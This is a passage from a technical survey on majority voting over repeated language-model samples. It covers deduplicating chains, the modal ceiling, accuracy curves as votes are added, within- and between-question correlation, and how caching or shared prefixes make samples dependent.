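As the sample grows, every line of reasoning appears at least once, and the counts after removing duplicates settle at two, three and one. These counts therefore estimate how many different lines of reasoning the model can produce for each answer, however rare they are. B almost certainly wins, even though the model answers A twice as often.

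In a more extreme case, one line of reasoning is sampled 97% of the time and leads to A, while three others are sampled 1% of the time each and lead to B. After 500 draws, an ordinary vote gives A a huge majority. If duplicates are removed before the vote, B almost certainly wins, usually by three to one.

The outcome also depends on how similar two chains must be before the program treats them as duplicates. If it removes only word-for-word copies, most long chains remain and the vote barely changes. If it treats all chains with the same answer as duplicates, every answer gets one vote. Different thresholds between these extremes can produce different winners.

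Removing duplicates makes sense if the chains were not separate draws. If a program rewords one finished chain four times, as some search methods in effect do, the five versions come from one draw and should count as one vote. Removing the four rewordings restores an independent sample.

Removing duplicates from chains that the model drew independently requires assuming instead that the number of distinct lines of reasoning behind an answer is a better guide to its correctness than the answer's probability. This has some intuitive appeal, since people often check a result by deriving it in a second way. But a model may solve an easy problem by the same correct method almost every time and make a different mistake each time it fails. Removing duplicates would then discard most of the correct votes and keep the wrong ones. Only tests on questions with known answers can show which pattern is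 more common.

Removing duplicates does not help find the most common answer. How A's six votes divide between its two lines of reasoning is irrelevant to A's total probability. *Certified Self-Consistency* describes the ordinary majority vote as the Bayes-optimal estimator of the most common answer when all wrong choices are equally bad. In other words, if no answer is favoured in advance, no other way of counting the same answers will identify the most common one more often.

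### When one ballot can change the winner

A single near-duplicate matters only in a close vote. Adding or deleting a ballot changes the leader's margin over a rival by at most one vote, so it can change the winner only if there is a tie, or if the leader is one vote ahead and the rule for breaking ties favours the runner-up. Replacing a ballot can move a vote from the leader to the runner-up, which shifts the margin by two, so it can also change the winner when the lead is two votes.

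In the ten-chain example, A leads B by three votes, so changing a single vote cannot make A lose. B needs three more votes to tie and four to win. Removing duplicates reverses the result only because A loses four votes at once.

Close votes are fairly common in small samples. *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution* (Shu, 2026) reports three runs in which GPT-4o mini answered each of 190 difficult problems from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, seven times. The lead was two or less in 158 of the 570 votes, or 28%. In the other 412, replacing one answer could not have changed the winner.

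Shu then replaced one of the seven ballots with another answer from the same model. Accuracy in the close votes rose by 4.5 percentage points, counting ties as wrong. An answer from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, raised it by 15.0 points. Shu explains the smaller gain by arguing that a new answer is more likely to be the model's most common one than are the scattered ballots that made the vote close.

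*From Discovery to Decision* (Li and Li, 2026) extends this reasoning to any number of remaining draws. With $r$ draws left, an answer can still win only if it trails the leader by no more than $r$ votes, or by fewer than $r$ if it would lose a tie. For example, if a wrong answer has five votes and the correct one has one, the correct answer cannot win with three draws left.

A program can stop sampling once too few draws remain for any other answer to catch up with the leading one. With 16 planned draws, this cut the number of calls by 28% on one set of questions and 30% on another, without changing any result. The rule depends only on vote counts, so it works even if later reasoning chains are copies of earlier ones.

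Li and Li prove that, for independent draws, the fraction of draws the rule needs approaches $1/(1+\gamma)$ as the planned total grows, where $\gamma$ is the gap. With a gap of 0.3, that is about 77%. The rule can never stop before half the draws are complete, because until then the remaining votes could all go to one rival and change the winner.

### The modal ceiling

With enough independent draws, the vote on every question settles on the model's most common answer. Accuracy over a benchmark therefore approaches the share of questions for which that answer is correct. *When More Sampling Hurts* calls this share the modal ceiling and estimates it from existing logs of a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The logs contain 256 answers to each of the 500 problems in MATH-500, sampled at a temperature of 0.8.

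| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average accuracy of a single sample | about 0.27 |
| Questions the model solves more than half the time | 0.20 |
| Questions the vote gets right | 0.45 |
| Questions with at least one correct sample (coverage) | 0.88 |

Voting accuracy reached 0.45 after about 64 samples and changed little after that. Voting was much more accurate than a single sample, mainly because wrong answers were often scattered. The correct answer had more than half of the model's probability on only 20% of the questions, so on about a quarter of the questions it won without a majority.

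On another 43% of the questions, the samples included the correct answer but the vote returned a wrong one. Feng and colleagues overstate the limitation when they write that a model is inherently unable to answer a question if its most common answer is wrong. This model produced the correct answer to most such questions, but not often enough for that answer to win the vote.

The logs also include the effective number of answers, which is one divided by the sum of the squared answer probabilities. Ten equally likely answers give a value of 10, while probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give about 2.2. The median for the MATH-500 questions was about 13.

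*When More Sampling Hurts* describes the 256 attempts as reducing to about 13, a figure that reflects how widely the answers are spread. All 256 can still be independent votes, because independence depends on whether one draw affects another. Five separate runs gave almost the same success rate for each question, so the plateau at 0.45 came from the answer distribution and not from dependence between samples.

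Voting accuracy plateaus for larger models too. With 10,000 samples per question on GSM8K, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 100% coverage, but its voting accuracy levelled off at 87%. On the harder MATH benchmark, Li and Li found that Llama-3-70B's coverage rose from 80.0% with 16 samples to 95.2% with 1,024, while its voting accuracy stayed near 60%.

The word "ceiling" is slightly misleading, because accuracy can be above this level when the vote has few samples. A small vote sometimes picks the correct answer by luck on a question where a wrong answer is more probable. This happens less often with more samples, so accuracy then falls towards the ceiling.

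### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

In *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions in high-school physics first rose and then fell as they increased the number of votes. They found the same pattern on 500 claims from AVERITEC, a fact-checking benchmark, using between two and 1,000 votes.

They attributed it to a mix of easy and hard questions. They call a question easy if the correct answer is the most probable one, and hard if some wrong answer is more probable. In one easy example from AVERITEC, the model gave the correct answer 67% of the time. In a hard example, it gave the correct answer 34% of the time and a wrong one 56% of the time. Adding votes therefore made the majority more likely to be right in the first example and wrong in the second.

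To see how these effects combine, consider a mixture of questions with two possible answers each. The model's success rate is 0.8 on 60% of the questions and 0.3 on the other 40%.

| Votes | Accuracy on easy questions | Accuracy on hard questions | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.300 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.216 | 0.624 |
| 5 | 0.942 | 0.163 | 0.630 |
| 7 | 0.967 | 0.126 | 0.630 |
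| 11 | 0.988 | 0.078 | 0.624 |
| 21 | 0.999 | 0.026 | 0.610 |
| Limit | 1 | 0 | 0.600 |

Voting over five samples is marginally more accurate than voting over seven, and voting over 11 is only marginally more accurate than voting over three. With unlimited samples, accuracy returns to exactly that of a single sample. The modal ceiling here is 0.600, and voting over any finite number of samples from three upward exceeds it.

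The reason for the turn lies in what two extra votes can do. Starting from an odd number of votes, $2n+1$, they can change the winner only if the leader is one vote ahead and both extra votes go to the other side. For a question with success rate $q$, subtracting the chance of losing a correct result from the chance of gaining one gives the change in accuracy:

$$\binom{2n+1}{n+1}\,\bigl(q(1-q)\bigr)^{n+1}(2q-1).$$

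The last factor is positive when $q$ is above one half and negative when it is below. The middle factor determines how quickly the effect shrinks. This factor shrinks more slowly for success rates near one half, because votes on those questions stay close for longer.

In the mixture, $q(1-q)$ is 0.16 for the easy questions and 0.21 for the hard ones. The gains on easy questions start out larger than the losses on hard ones, partly because there are more easy questions, but the gains shrink faster. From one vote to three, the total gain on easy questions is about 1.7 times the total loss on hard ones. From three to five it is 1.3 times the loss. From five to seven the two are almost equal, and beyond seven votes the loss is larger.

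Chen and colleagues give a formula for the best number of votes in mixtures of this kind. Here it gives 5.96, which is consistent with the near-tie between five and seven. Their printed conditions for when accuracy rises or falls would wrongly classify this mixture as one where accuracy always rises, because the proof reverses an inequality. The paper's formula for the effect of two extra votes gives the correct result.

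Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, uses the same mixture as an example and extends the analysis to any mixture of success rates, still with two possible answers. Voting raises accuracy on questions with a success rate of 0.7 by as much as it lowers accuracy on questions with a success rate of 0.3, so a benchmark with equal numbers of each has an average accuracy of 50% for any number of votes. How average accuracy changes with the number of votes depends only on the difference, at each distance from one half, between the share of questions above and the share below.

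If questions with success rates above one half are at least as common as those below it at every distance from one half, more votes never reduce accuracy, although each increase brings a smaller gain. Accuracy can change direction only if the balance between easy and hard questions differs between distances. In the 60/40 mixture, the easy questions are 0.3 above one half and the hard ones are 0.2 below it. The questions nearer to one half eventually determine whether accuracy rises or falls, so in this mixture it eventually falls. When the easy questions are nearer, accuracy can fall at first and then recover, as Chen and colleagues found in a simulation with success rates of 0.65 and 0.1.

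Starting accuracy alone is therefore a poor predictor of the effect of more votes. Liu constructs five benchmarks that all start at 75%. Accuracy never changes on one, falls quickly on another, and rises slowly on a third. On the fourth it rises and then falls, and on the fifth it dips and then rises. A curve can change direction infinitely many times, but its rises and falls together never total more than 50 percentage points.

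This also limits what a test with few samples per question can establish. If researchers draw $J$ labelled samples for each question, they can estimate the accuracy of votes with up to $J$ ballots. Liu proves that different benchmarks can match exactly on such data and still differ in accuracy for larger votes, however many questions the test includes. Five samples per question would reveal the rise in accuracy in the mixture above but could not establish the fall without further assumptions.

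All of these curves assume independent draws, so a benchmark score that falls as the number of samples grows is not evidence that the chains copied one another.

### How errors shrink across a benchmark

On a single question, the chance that the vote misses the model's most probable answer shrinks exponentially with the number of samples. The average over many questions shrinks much more slowly, because some questions have two answers that are almost equally probable. Feng and colleagues show that this average error often follows a power law, in which each doubling of the number of samples divides the error by the same factor.

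In the main theoretical case, the error on questions whose most common answer is correct falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many samples. After $n$ samples, the unsettled questions are mostly those with a margin below about $1/n$. The margin is $(\sqrt{p_1}-\sqrt{p_2})^2$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of the most common and second most common answers. If small values of $\sqrt{p_1}-\sqrt{p_2}$ are about equally common, the share of questions with a margin below $1/n$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

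In experiments by Feng and colleagues, the error on free-response questions consistently followed a power law at temperatures from 0.4 to 1. It fell towards a limit above zero, since voting cannot correct questions whose most common answer is wrong. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy often rose and fell instead. Free-response errors can scatter over many values, but Feng and colleagues suggest that multiple choice forces errors onto a few options, so a wrong answer is more often the most common one.

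A few close questions account for most of the remaining error, so giving every question the same number of samples is wasteful. Feng and colleagues developed a method that moves samples to uncertain questions as results come in, and it needed 6.8 times fewer samples on average than ordinary self-consistency. If the margins were known in advance, the best plan would give no samples to the closest questions, because those samples would help more on other questions.

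Liu and colleagues measure how often a vote with a limited number of samples finds the model's most common answer, which is the answer an unlimited vote would give, even when that answer is wrong. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, their method did this every time with up to 75% fewer samples than dividing samples equally among the questions when all the questions were available from the start, and up to 55% fewer when questions arrived one at a time.

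## How many independent votes a set of samples is worth

The results so far assume that the samples for a question are independent. Several papers dispute this, describing repeated samples from one model as correlated votes, so that eight samples may be worth fewer than three independent votes. Much of the disagreement comes from confusing correlation across a benchmark with correlation within a single question. The same samples can be strongly correlated across a benchmark and still be independent on every question in it.

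### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for majority voting goes back to a theorem that Condorcet published in 1785. In it, an odd number of voters choose between two options, one of which is correct, and each voter is independently right with the same probability, above one half. Adding voters then makes the majority more likely to be right, and its accuracy approaches 100%. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority vote among three is right 64.8% of the time, among 11 about 75%, and among 101 about 98%.

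Independence is a demanding assumption because, as Dietrich and Spiekermann explain in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), common causes can make votes correlated even when no voter influences another. For example, jurors hear the same witnesses and sit in the same hot room. If one juror gets the verdict wrong, the evidence was probably misleading, so the other jurors are more likely to be wrong too.

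*The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified* (Dietrich, 2008) describes a theorem by Ladha that allows correlated votes. Apart from some technical conditions, the theorem requires only that swapping any two voters leaves the probabilities unchanged. A majority is still more likely to be right than one voter, but its accuracy stops short of 100% except in extreme cases.

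In the worst case, correlation removes all the benefit of voting. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) analyses a model in which each voter copies an equally accurate opinion leader with probability $\pi$ and otherwise judges alone. Two votes are certain to match if both voters copy the leader, which happens with probability $\pi^2$, and are independent otherwise, so their correlation is $\pi^2$. Suppose the voters are right 60% of the time on their own and copy the leader 55% of the time, which gives a correlation of about 0.3. Each vote is then right 82% of the time when the leader is right and 27% of the time when the leader is wrong. With many voters, the majority almost always matches the leader's choice, so it is right only about 60% of the time, the same as a single voter.

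Dietrich mainly argues that the theorem's two assumptions hold under different conditions. On one fixed problem, all the common causes are fixed too, so we can reasonably treat the votes as independent. But nobody can know whether voters are more often right than wrong on that problem without knowing whether its evidence is misleading. If the problem is instead drawn at random from a large class, voters are probably right more often than not, but their votes are correlated because some problems mislead nearly everyone.

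The fixed-problem case is unusually simple for repeated samples from a language model, because only the random draws differ. A bias the model picked up in training is a common cause in Dietrich's sense, but it is the same on every draw, so it affects the probability of each answer without making the draws depend on each other.

### The effective number of votes

The usual way to express correlation between votes is to convert them into a smaller number of independent ones. Let $Y_i$ equal 1 if sample $i$ is correct and 0 otherwise. Suppose each sample is correct with probability $p$ and any two have correlation $r$. Each $Y_i$ has variance $p(1-p)$, and each pair has covariance $r\,p(1-p)$. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. With $n$ samples there are $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances, counting each pair in both orders, so

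$$\operatorname{Var}\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i\Bigr) = n\,p(1-p)\,\bigl[1+(n-1)r\bigr].$$

Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the share of correct samples. For $m$ independent samples that variance would be $p(1-p)/m$. The two are equal when

$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r},$$

which is the effective number of votes. As $n$ grows, it approaches $1/r$. Eight votes with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 8/3.1, or about 2.6 independent votes, and no number of further votes can bring the total above 3.3.

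| Votes | r = 0.001 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.9 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| 64 | 60 | 8.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| Limit | 1,000 | 10 | 3.3 |

The formula comes from survey research, where people in one household tend to give similar answers. *When More Sampling Hurts*, by Bay and Yearick, applies it to repeated samples and points out that the correlation can differ between pairs. If it does, $r$ is the average over all pairs.

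In the ten-chain example, suppose a program produced the five nearly identical chains for A by rewording one chain, while the other five came from separate draws. Ten of the 45 pairs then have a correlation of 1 and the rest have 0, so the average correlation is 0.22 and the ten votes are worth 3.3 independent ones. Deleting the four copies would leave six independent votes. Keeping the copies is therefore worse than deleting them, because they give one draw five times the weight of any other.

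The effective number is exact for the variance of the share of correct samples, but it does not determine how often the majority is right. In the opinion-leader example, the formula gives a large crowd about 3.3 effective votes. The crowd's majority is right 60% of the time, while a majority of just three independent voters would be right 64.8% of the time.

### Correlation within and between questions

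A model might have a 90% chance of answering each question correctly in one half of a benchmark and a 10% chance in the other half, with every sample drawn independently. If the first sample on a randomly chosen question is right, the question is probably an easy one, and the chance that a second sample is right rises from 50% to 82%. Across the benchmark, the correlation between the correctness of two samples on the same question is 0.64.

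The 0.64 is a between-question correlation, which comes entirely from differences in difficulty. On any one question, whether the first sample is right does not change the chance that the second is right. The within-question correlation is therefore zero, and ten samples are worth ten votes. Putting 0.64 into the formula would wrongly reduce them to 1.5 votes.

Voting leaves the benchmark's average at 50% because the gains on the easy questions exactly offset the losses on the hard ones. The average would also be 50% if the votes were copies, so it is easy to mistake them for copies.

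Between-question correlation limits how precisely samples can measure a model's general accuracy. In predicting performance on new questions of the same kind, the main uncertainty is whether the benchmark happens to contain unusually easy or hard questions, and repeating the same questions cannot reduce that uncertainty.

Bay and Yearick estimated this correlation from existing logs with 10,000 independent samples per question.

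| Benchmark | Model | Average accuracy | Between-question correlation | Effective number, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.77 | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.93 | 0.41 | 2.5 |
| MATH | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.27 | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| MATH | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.48 | 0.61 | 1.6 |

For measuring general accuracy, 10,000 samples of one question are therefore worth about two samples from different questions. For this purpose, Bay and Yearick recommend taking about two samples per question and spending the rest of the budget on more questions.

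In the MATH-500 logs from the small Llama model, average accuracy is about 0.27 and the between-question correlation is 0.40. With one sample for each of the 500 questions, the standard error of the estimated accuracy is about 2.0 percentage points. With 256 samples each, it falls only to 1.3 points. Treating all 128,000 samples as independent would give 0.12 points, about a tenth of the true figure. However, if the aim is only to estimate the average on these 500 questions, differences in difficulty add no uncertainty, and the standard error is about 0.1 points.

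Bay and Yearick estimated the within-question correlation from the five separate runs in these logs, each with 256 answers to every question. If something in a run made all its samples slightly better or slightly worse, a question's success rate would vary between runs by more than expected by chance. They measured how much each question's rate varied across the five runs and subtracted the variation expected from drawing only 256 samples. The remainder gave a within-question correlation of about 0.0007 (95% confidence interval 0.0005 to 0.0009).

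For a question with a success rate of 30%, the rates from different runs would vary by chance alone with a standard deviation of 2.9 percentage points. A correlation of 0.0007 between samples raises the standard deviation to 3.1 points. With that correlation, 64 votes are worth about 61 independent votes, and the limit, however many samples are drawn, is above 1,400.

The two correlations combine into the one that a researcher would get by pooling all the samples from a run. If $r_b$ is the correlation between questions and $r_w$ the correlation within them, the pooled correlation is

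$$r = r_b + (1-r_b)\,r_w.$$

With the estimates from the five runs, this gives a correlation of 0.402, almost all of which comes from difficulty. The correlation computed directly from the pooled samples was 0.401.

The estimate covers one small model at one temperature, and it concerns only whether samples are correct. Even if the samples' correctness looked independent, their wrong answers could in principle depend on one another, which would matter in a plurality vote.

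### Claims that repeated samples are correlated votes

*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026), a report on an entry to AIMO 3, a mathematics competition for AI systems, gives the formula for the effective number of votes. Nitarach expects attempts to be correlated because the same model with the same prompt makes the same systematic mistakes whatever the random seed. The example worked out above, eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3, comes from this report.

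The observation about mistakes is sound, but it does not imply that samples are correlated within a question. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a question 80% of the time, seeing seven independent samples does not help predict the eighth any better than the 80% figure does. The eight samples still count as eight independent votes, and the vote fails because the model's most common answer is wrong (the modal ceiling).

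The figure of 0.3 is only an illustration. When Nitarach tried to measure the correlation, all 19 estimates were negative, from −0.50 to −0.07. Nitarach concluded that the errors were already uncorrelated, and used this to explain why giving the voters different prompts did not help. But the estimates contain no information about correlation. For a question with $v$ correct answers out of $N$, the report's formula is

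$$\hat{r} = \frac{\dfrac{v(v-1)}{N(N-1)} - \hat{p}^2}{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}, \qquad \hat{p} = \frac{v}{N}.$$

The numerator simplifies to $-\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/(N-1)$, so the result is $-1/(N-1)$ whenever at least one vote is right and at least one is wrong. This gives −0.50 for three votes, −0.143 for eight and −0.067 for 16, as in the report. For a given $N$, independent voters would therefore produce the same value as voters who mostly copied one another.

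The formula fails because it estimates the success rate from the same votes it then tests for correlation. If four of eight votes are correct, removing one correct vote leaves three correct out of seven, so the remaining votes always look slightly less likely to be correct. Estimating the correlation on one question requires several separate runs, as in Bay and Yearick's analysis.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, describe repeated samples from one model as near-clones. They asked 28 models to approve or reject claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers to questions. Each model judged every item once at temperature 0 and three times at temperature 0.7. The correlation between one model's repeated votes had a median of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84.

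They calculated these correlations across items, separately for the items that deserved approval and those that did not. Within each group, the correct verdict is the same but difficulty still varies, so the result includes between-question correlation. If a model always approves one flawed program and always rejects another, its repeated votes are perfectly correlated across the two programs. Once the program is fixed, every vote is already determined, so one vote cannot help predict the next.

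The figures are also on a different scale from the $r$ in the formula. Li and Hai assume that each vote reflects a hidden, continuous score and estimate the correlation between those scores. If half the votes are approvals, a correlation of 0.84 between the scores corresponds to about 0.64 between the votes.

Even so, their practical finding holds. Taking a majority of three samples from the same model reduced the average loss, a weighted measure of wrong approvals and rejections, by only 0.001. The models nearly always repeated their verdict on a given item, so voting had little random error to remove. Li and Hai also derive a limit on the accuracy of large correlated committees. For repeated samples from one model, the limiting error is the share of items on which the model is wrong more than half the time, which is the two-answer version of the modal ceiling.

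Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* that language-model agents "are not independent voters", because they often share training data, biases and cues from their prompts. They do not support this with a measured correlation. In some of the systems they study, agents debate before they vote, so one agent's answer can influence another's. When samples are drawn separately from a single model, the shared training is part of the fixed answer distribution. In their own tests, self-consistency raised average accuracy across four benchmarks from 48.6% with a single chain to 53.2%.

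| Source | Reported correlation | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| *When More Sampling Hurts*, four logs | 0.41 to 0.61 | Differences in difficulty between questions |
| *When More Sampling Hurts*, five runs | 0.0007 | Dependence between samples on one question |
| Li and Hai, same model | Median 1.00, mean 0.84 | Repeated votes compared across items, on a hidden scale |
| Nitarach | −0.50 to −0.07 | The number of votes |
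| Yang and colleagues | None | An argument about shared training and prompts |

Only the estimate from the five runs bears directly on whether votes on one question need discounting, and it implies almost no discount.

### Agreement on wrong answers

In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examine the answers themselves, not only whether they are correct. They ask how much of the agreement on a winning wrong answer would arise even if every sample were independent.

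Their data contain several runs for many questions, each run being a set of 32 or 50 samples. They take a run whose winning answer is wrong and record its agreement. They use the other runs on the same question to estimate how often the model is right and how its wrong answers are distributed. From these probabilities they simulate independent votes, keep the simulated runs with a wrong winner, and compare the average agreement of those runs with the recorded agreement. If real runs had an agreement of 80% and simulated runs 60%, fixed answer preferences would account for 75% of the agreement. The estimates must exclude the run being examined, because otherwise it would help to predict its own agreement.

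Zhang and colleagues collected new data for five open-weight models from the Qwen and Gemma families, with four runs of 32 samples per question at a temperature of 0.7. The questions came from GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition with numerical answers. In all ten combinations of model and benchmark, the simulated agreement was between 100% and 106% of the real agreement. The small excess arises because preferences estimated from only three other runs look slightly more concentrated than they are. They found nearly the same excess when they ran the same analysis on artificial votes that were independent by design.

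Independent draws from a lopsided answer distribution are enough to explain why these models' samples agree on wrong answers. There is no sign that samples in the same run influenced one another.

For OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions, fixed preferences reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA-Diamond but only 59% to 78% on AIME. The open-weight models' low accuracy on AIME does not seem to explain why their results differ from these. Four of the five solved few AIME problems, but Qwen3.5-122B was right 22% of the time, within the GPT-4.1 models' range of 12% to 38%, and its simulated agreement still fully matched the real figure.

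The GPT-4.1 data came from an earlier project in which 53 people on a graduate course each wrote their own prompts, so two runs on the same question could use different prompts, whereas every open-weight run on a benchmark used the same procedure. The GPT-4.1 files do not record the temperature or the exact model version.

Different prompts could produce the shortfall even if the samples within each run were independent. Suppose one prompt leads the model to answer 12 on 90% of samples, another leads it to answer 15 just as often, and both answers are wrong. Agreement within each run is about 90%. Combining runs from both prompts gives each answer about 45%, so simulated votes drawn from the combined distribution have an agreement of only about 50%. The samples are independent given the prompt, but the analysis combines runs of the same question across prompts.

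The published results fit this explanation. The data contain nearly seven runs per question for GPT-4.1 mini without worked reasoning in the prompt, compared with about two and a half elsewhere. Combining more runs mixes more prompts, and this version had the lowest figure on both benchmarks, 59% on AIME and 81% on GPQA-Diamond. Zhang and colleagues also simulated answer preferences that varied from run to run. On AIME, the simulation produced 1.4 to 2.1 times the real agreement, which is more than enough to cover the shortfall but too much for the simulation to be an accurate model of the data either.

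There may still be a real difference between the models. All the GPT-4.1 results come from the course and all the open-weight results come from the controlled procedure, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the model from the effect of the collection method. Running GPT-4.1 with one fixed prompt and recorded settings would separate them.

### What two labelled calls can identify

Estimating the within-question correlation took 1,280 samples per question. Measuring how a model's success rate varies between questions takes much less data. Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, does so with two samples per question on a set of questions with known answers. The method applies to decisions with two possible answers and assumes that the two samples are independent once the question is fixed.

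Let $q$ be the model's success rate on a question. The share of correct samples estimates the average of $q$, written $\mu$. The chance that both samples are correct on a given question is $q^2$, so the share of questions with two correct samples estimates the average of $q^2$, written $\nu$. Together they give the variance of the success rate, $\nu-\mu^2$, and the between-question correlation,

$$r_b = \frac{\nu-\mu^2}{\mu(1-\mu)}.$$

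One sample per question cannot do this, because it gives only the average success rate, which does not show whether voting will help.

In one of Liu's tests, Llama 3.1 8B judged whether pairs of questions were duplicates, at a temperature of 2. It judged each of 6,144 sampled pairs twice. Both judgements were right in 2,868 cases, exactly one was right in 2,310, and both were wrong in 966. Accuracy was therefore 65.5% and $\nu$, the share of pairs judged correctly both times, was 46.7%, giving a correlation of 0.17 between the correctness of the two judgements.

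These two averages also limit the accuracy of a three-vote majority, which must lie between

$$\nu + \frac{2(\mu-\nu)^2}{1-\mu} \quad\text{and}\quad 3\nu - \frac{2\nu^2}{\mu}.$$

For the duplicate questions, the limits on three-vote accuracy are 67.2% and 73.5%, so three votes should beat one. The lower limit exceeds single-sample accuracy whenever cases with exactly one correct judgement are more than twice as common as cases with two wrong ones, and here there are 2,310 of the first and 966 of the second. After allowing for sampling error, Liu could guarantee a gain of 0.7 percentage points. A third judgement on 1,024 of the cases gave an actual gain of 3.2 points.

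Two samples per question can also show that voting is not worth the extra compute. A majority vote over three samples can change accuracy by at most half the rate at which two samples disagree. At a temperature of 0.2, two samples from Qwen2.5-7B disagreed on only 0.6% of 8,192 questions about whether a sentence answers a question, so three votes could change accuracy on those questions by at most about 0.3 percentage points. This check needs no answer key, because with two options a disagreement means one sample is right and the other wrong.

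Ranking models by single-sample accuracy can give the wrong order for majority voting. On the same task, with one sample, Phi-4-mini at temperature 2 was 0.9 points less accurate than Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 0.2, but with five votes it was 1.0 point more accurate.

Two samples provide much less information about large votes. Suppose a model's accuracy is 60% and the between-question correlation is 0.3. The model might be right 72% of the time on five sixths of the questions and never on the rest, in which case unlimited voting would raise its accuracy to 83%. Or it might always be right on 31% of the questions and right 42% of the time on the others, in which case unlimited voting would lower its accuracy to 31%. Both models would give the same expected counts in Liu's test and the same effective number of votes.

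When a question has more than two possible answers, the correct one can win with fewer than half the votes, so only the lower limit still holds.

Two samples per question are also not enough to test the assumption that they are independent. The counts directly measure the pooled correlation, which equals the between-question correlation only if the within-question part is zero. Liu warns that feedback between calls or hidden reuse of the serving system's state could break the assumption. If the two samples on each question shared part of their reasoning, the extra agreement would have the same effect on the counts as a wider spread of difficulty.

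## Search and shared text that multiply one line of reasoning

Samples often share part of their reasoning. To save time or spend more effort on promising ideas, programs reuse stored responses, prompt for an answer from the same chain of reasoning several times, generate several continuations of the same opening, or copy the partial solutions that a scoring model rates highly. Each practice can cause a single sample to count as several votes.

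### Stored responses and repeated seeds

A typical cache stores one response for each prompt and returns it whenever the prompt is repeated. *Statistical Independence Aware Caching for LLM Workflows* (Dai, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of LangChain, a popular framework for building programs on language models. A program that asks a question ten times through such a cache gets the same reasoning chain ten times, so the votes agree 100% regardless of the model's answer distribution.

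Reusing a random seed normally produces duplicate text too. *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) reused seeds deliberately to compare two search methods. Both methods started each problem with the same random numbers, so they produced identical text until their procedures first diverged. This makes a comparison fairer, but it would distort a majority vote by counting the same reasoning more than once.

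Dai and colleagues instead store a sequence of separately drawn responses for each prompt. The programmer marks which parts of a program reuse stored responses and which draw new ones. In their test on 100 programming problems, the first run cost $1.10 and a replay cost nothing. Votes within a replayed run are still independent, but a replay is not evidence that a new run would give the same result.

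Unlike reusing stored responses, prefix caching is harmless, because it saves only the model's internal calculations for a prompt and the model still draws a fresh response. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), which identifies models from repeated one-token answers, found prefix caching in 13.4% of its requests. It also found 2,040 sets of repeated calls at a temperature of 1 in which all the calls within a set gave the same answer, but none of these sets had the near-instant response times that stored responses would produce. Identical answers alone are therefore weak evidence of response caching.

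### Repeated readings of one chain

A program can also collect many answers from one unfinished chain. It interrupts the reasoning at intervals, adds a phrase such as "Final Answer:", records the model's reply and lets the original chain continue. If several replies in a row agree, the program stops early to save tokens. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) call this self-consensus in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*.

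Each reply comes from a longer portion of the same text, so the replies are not independent votes. If an early step is wrong, the mistake affects every reply after it until a later step corrects it. On one problem, a model gave the same wrong answer, 37, ten times in a row before reaching the correct answer, 46.

Mo and colleagues took 1,500 reasoning chains from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on MATH-500 and read the current answer from each one every 64 tokens. In 1,477 of the chains, three consecutive readings agreed, with no hedging words. The agreed answer was correct 50.5% of the time, while the same chains were correct 90.7% of the time when they ran to the end.

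Requiring more matching readings before stopping made it less common to stop on an answer that later changed, but it removed most of the saving. With 12 matching readings, the rule saved 32% of the tokens, and 10.6% of its stops were on an answer that the chain later changed. With 30, it saved 8%, and 7.2% of its stops were on such an answer. Of the 216 such stops under the 12-reading rule, 155 replaced a correct final answer with a wrong one and 16 did the reverse.

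They then tried 3,520 versions of the rule against three standards fixed in advance. The loosest allowed accuracy to fall by up to 3.5 percentage points if the rule saved at least 30% of the tokens. No version met any of the standards. A method that stops when the model is confident in a trial answer met all three. On the strictest, it lost 0.33 points of accuracy and saved 28% of the tokens.

Part of the problem is that an early reading forces the model to answer before it has settled on an answer. Two differently worded requests at the same point gave different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of a chain and 16% of the time in the final third. Mo and colleagues did not directly vary how dependent the readings were on each other, so their experiments cannot separate the effect of dependence from the effect of asking too early. Either way, 12 matching readings show that one chain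 has kept its answer for a while, and that chain should have one vote when it finishes.

### Branches from a shared prefix

Branching lies between copying a whole chain and drawing a new one. The program keeps the beginning of a chain, called a prefix, and samples several endings for it. Let $Q$ be the chance that an ending grown from a particular prefix is correct, and let $p$ be its average over all prefixes the model might write. Two endings of one prefix are independent once the prefix is fixed, so their correlation has the same form as the between-question correlation, with prefixes in place of questions:

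$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(Q)}{p(1-p)}.$$

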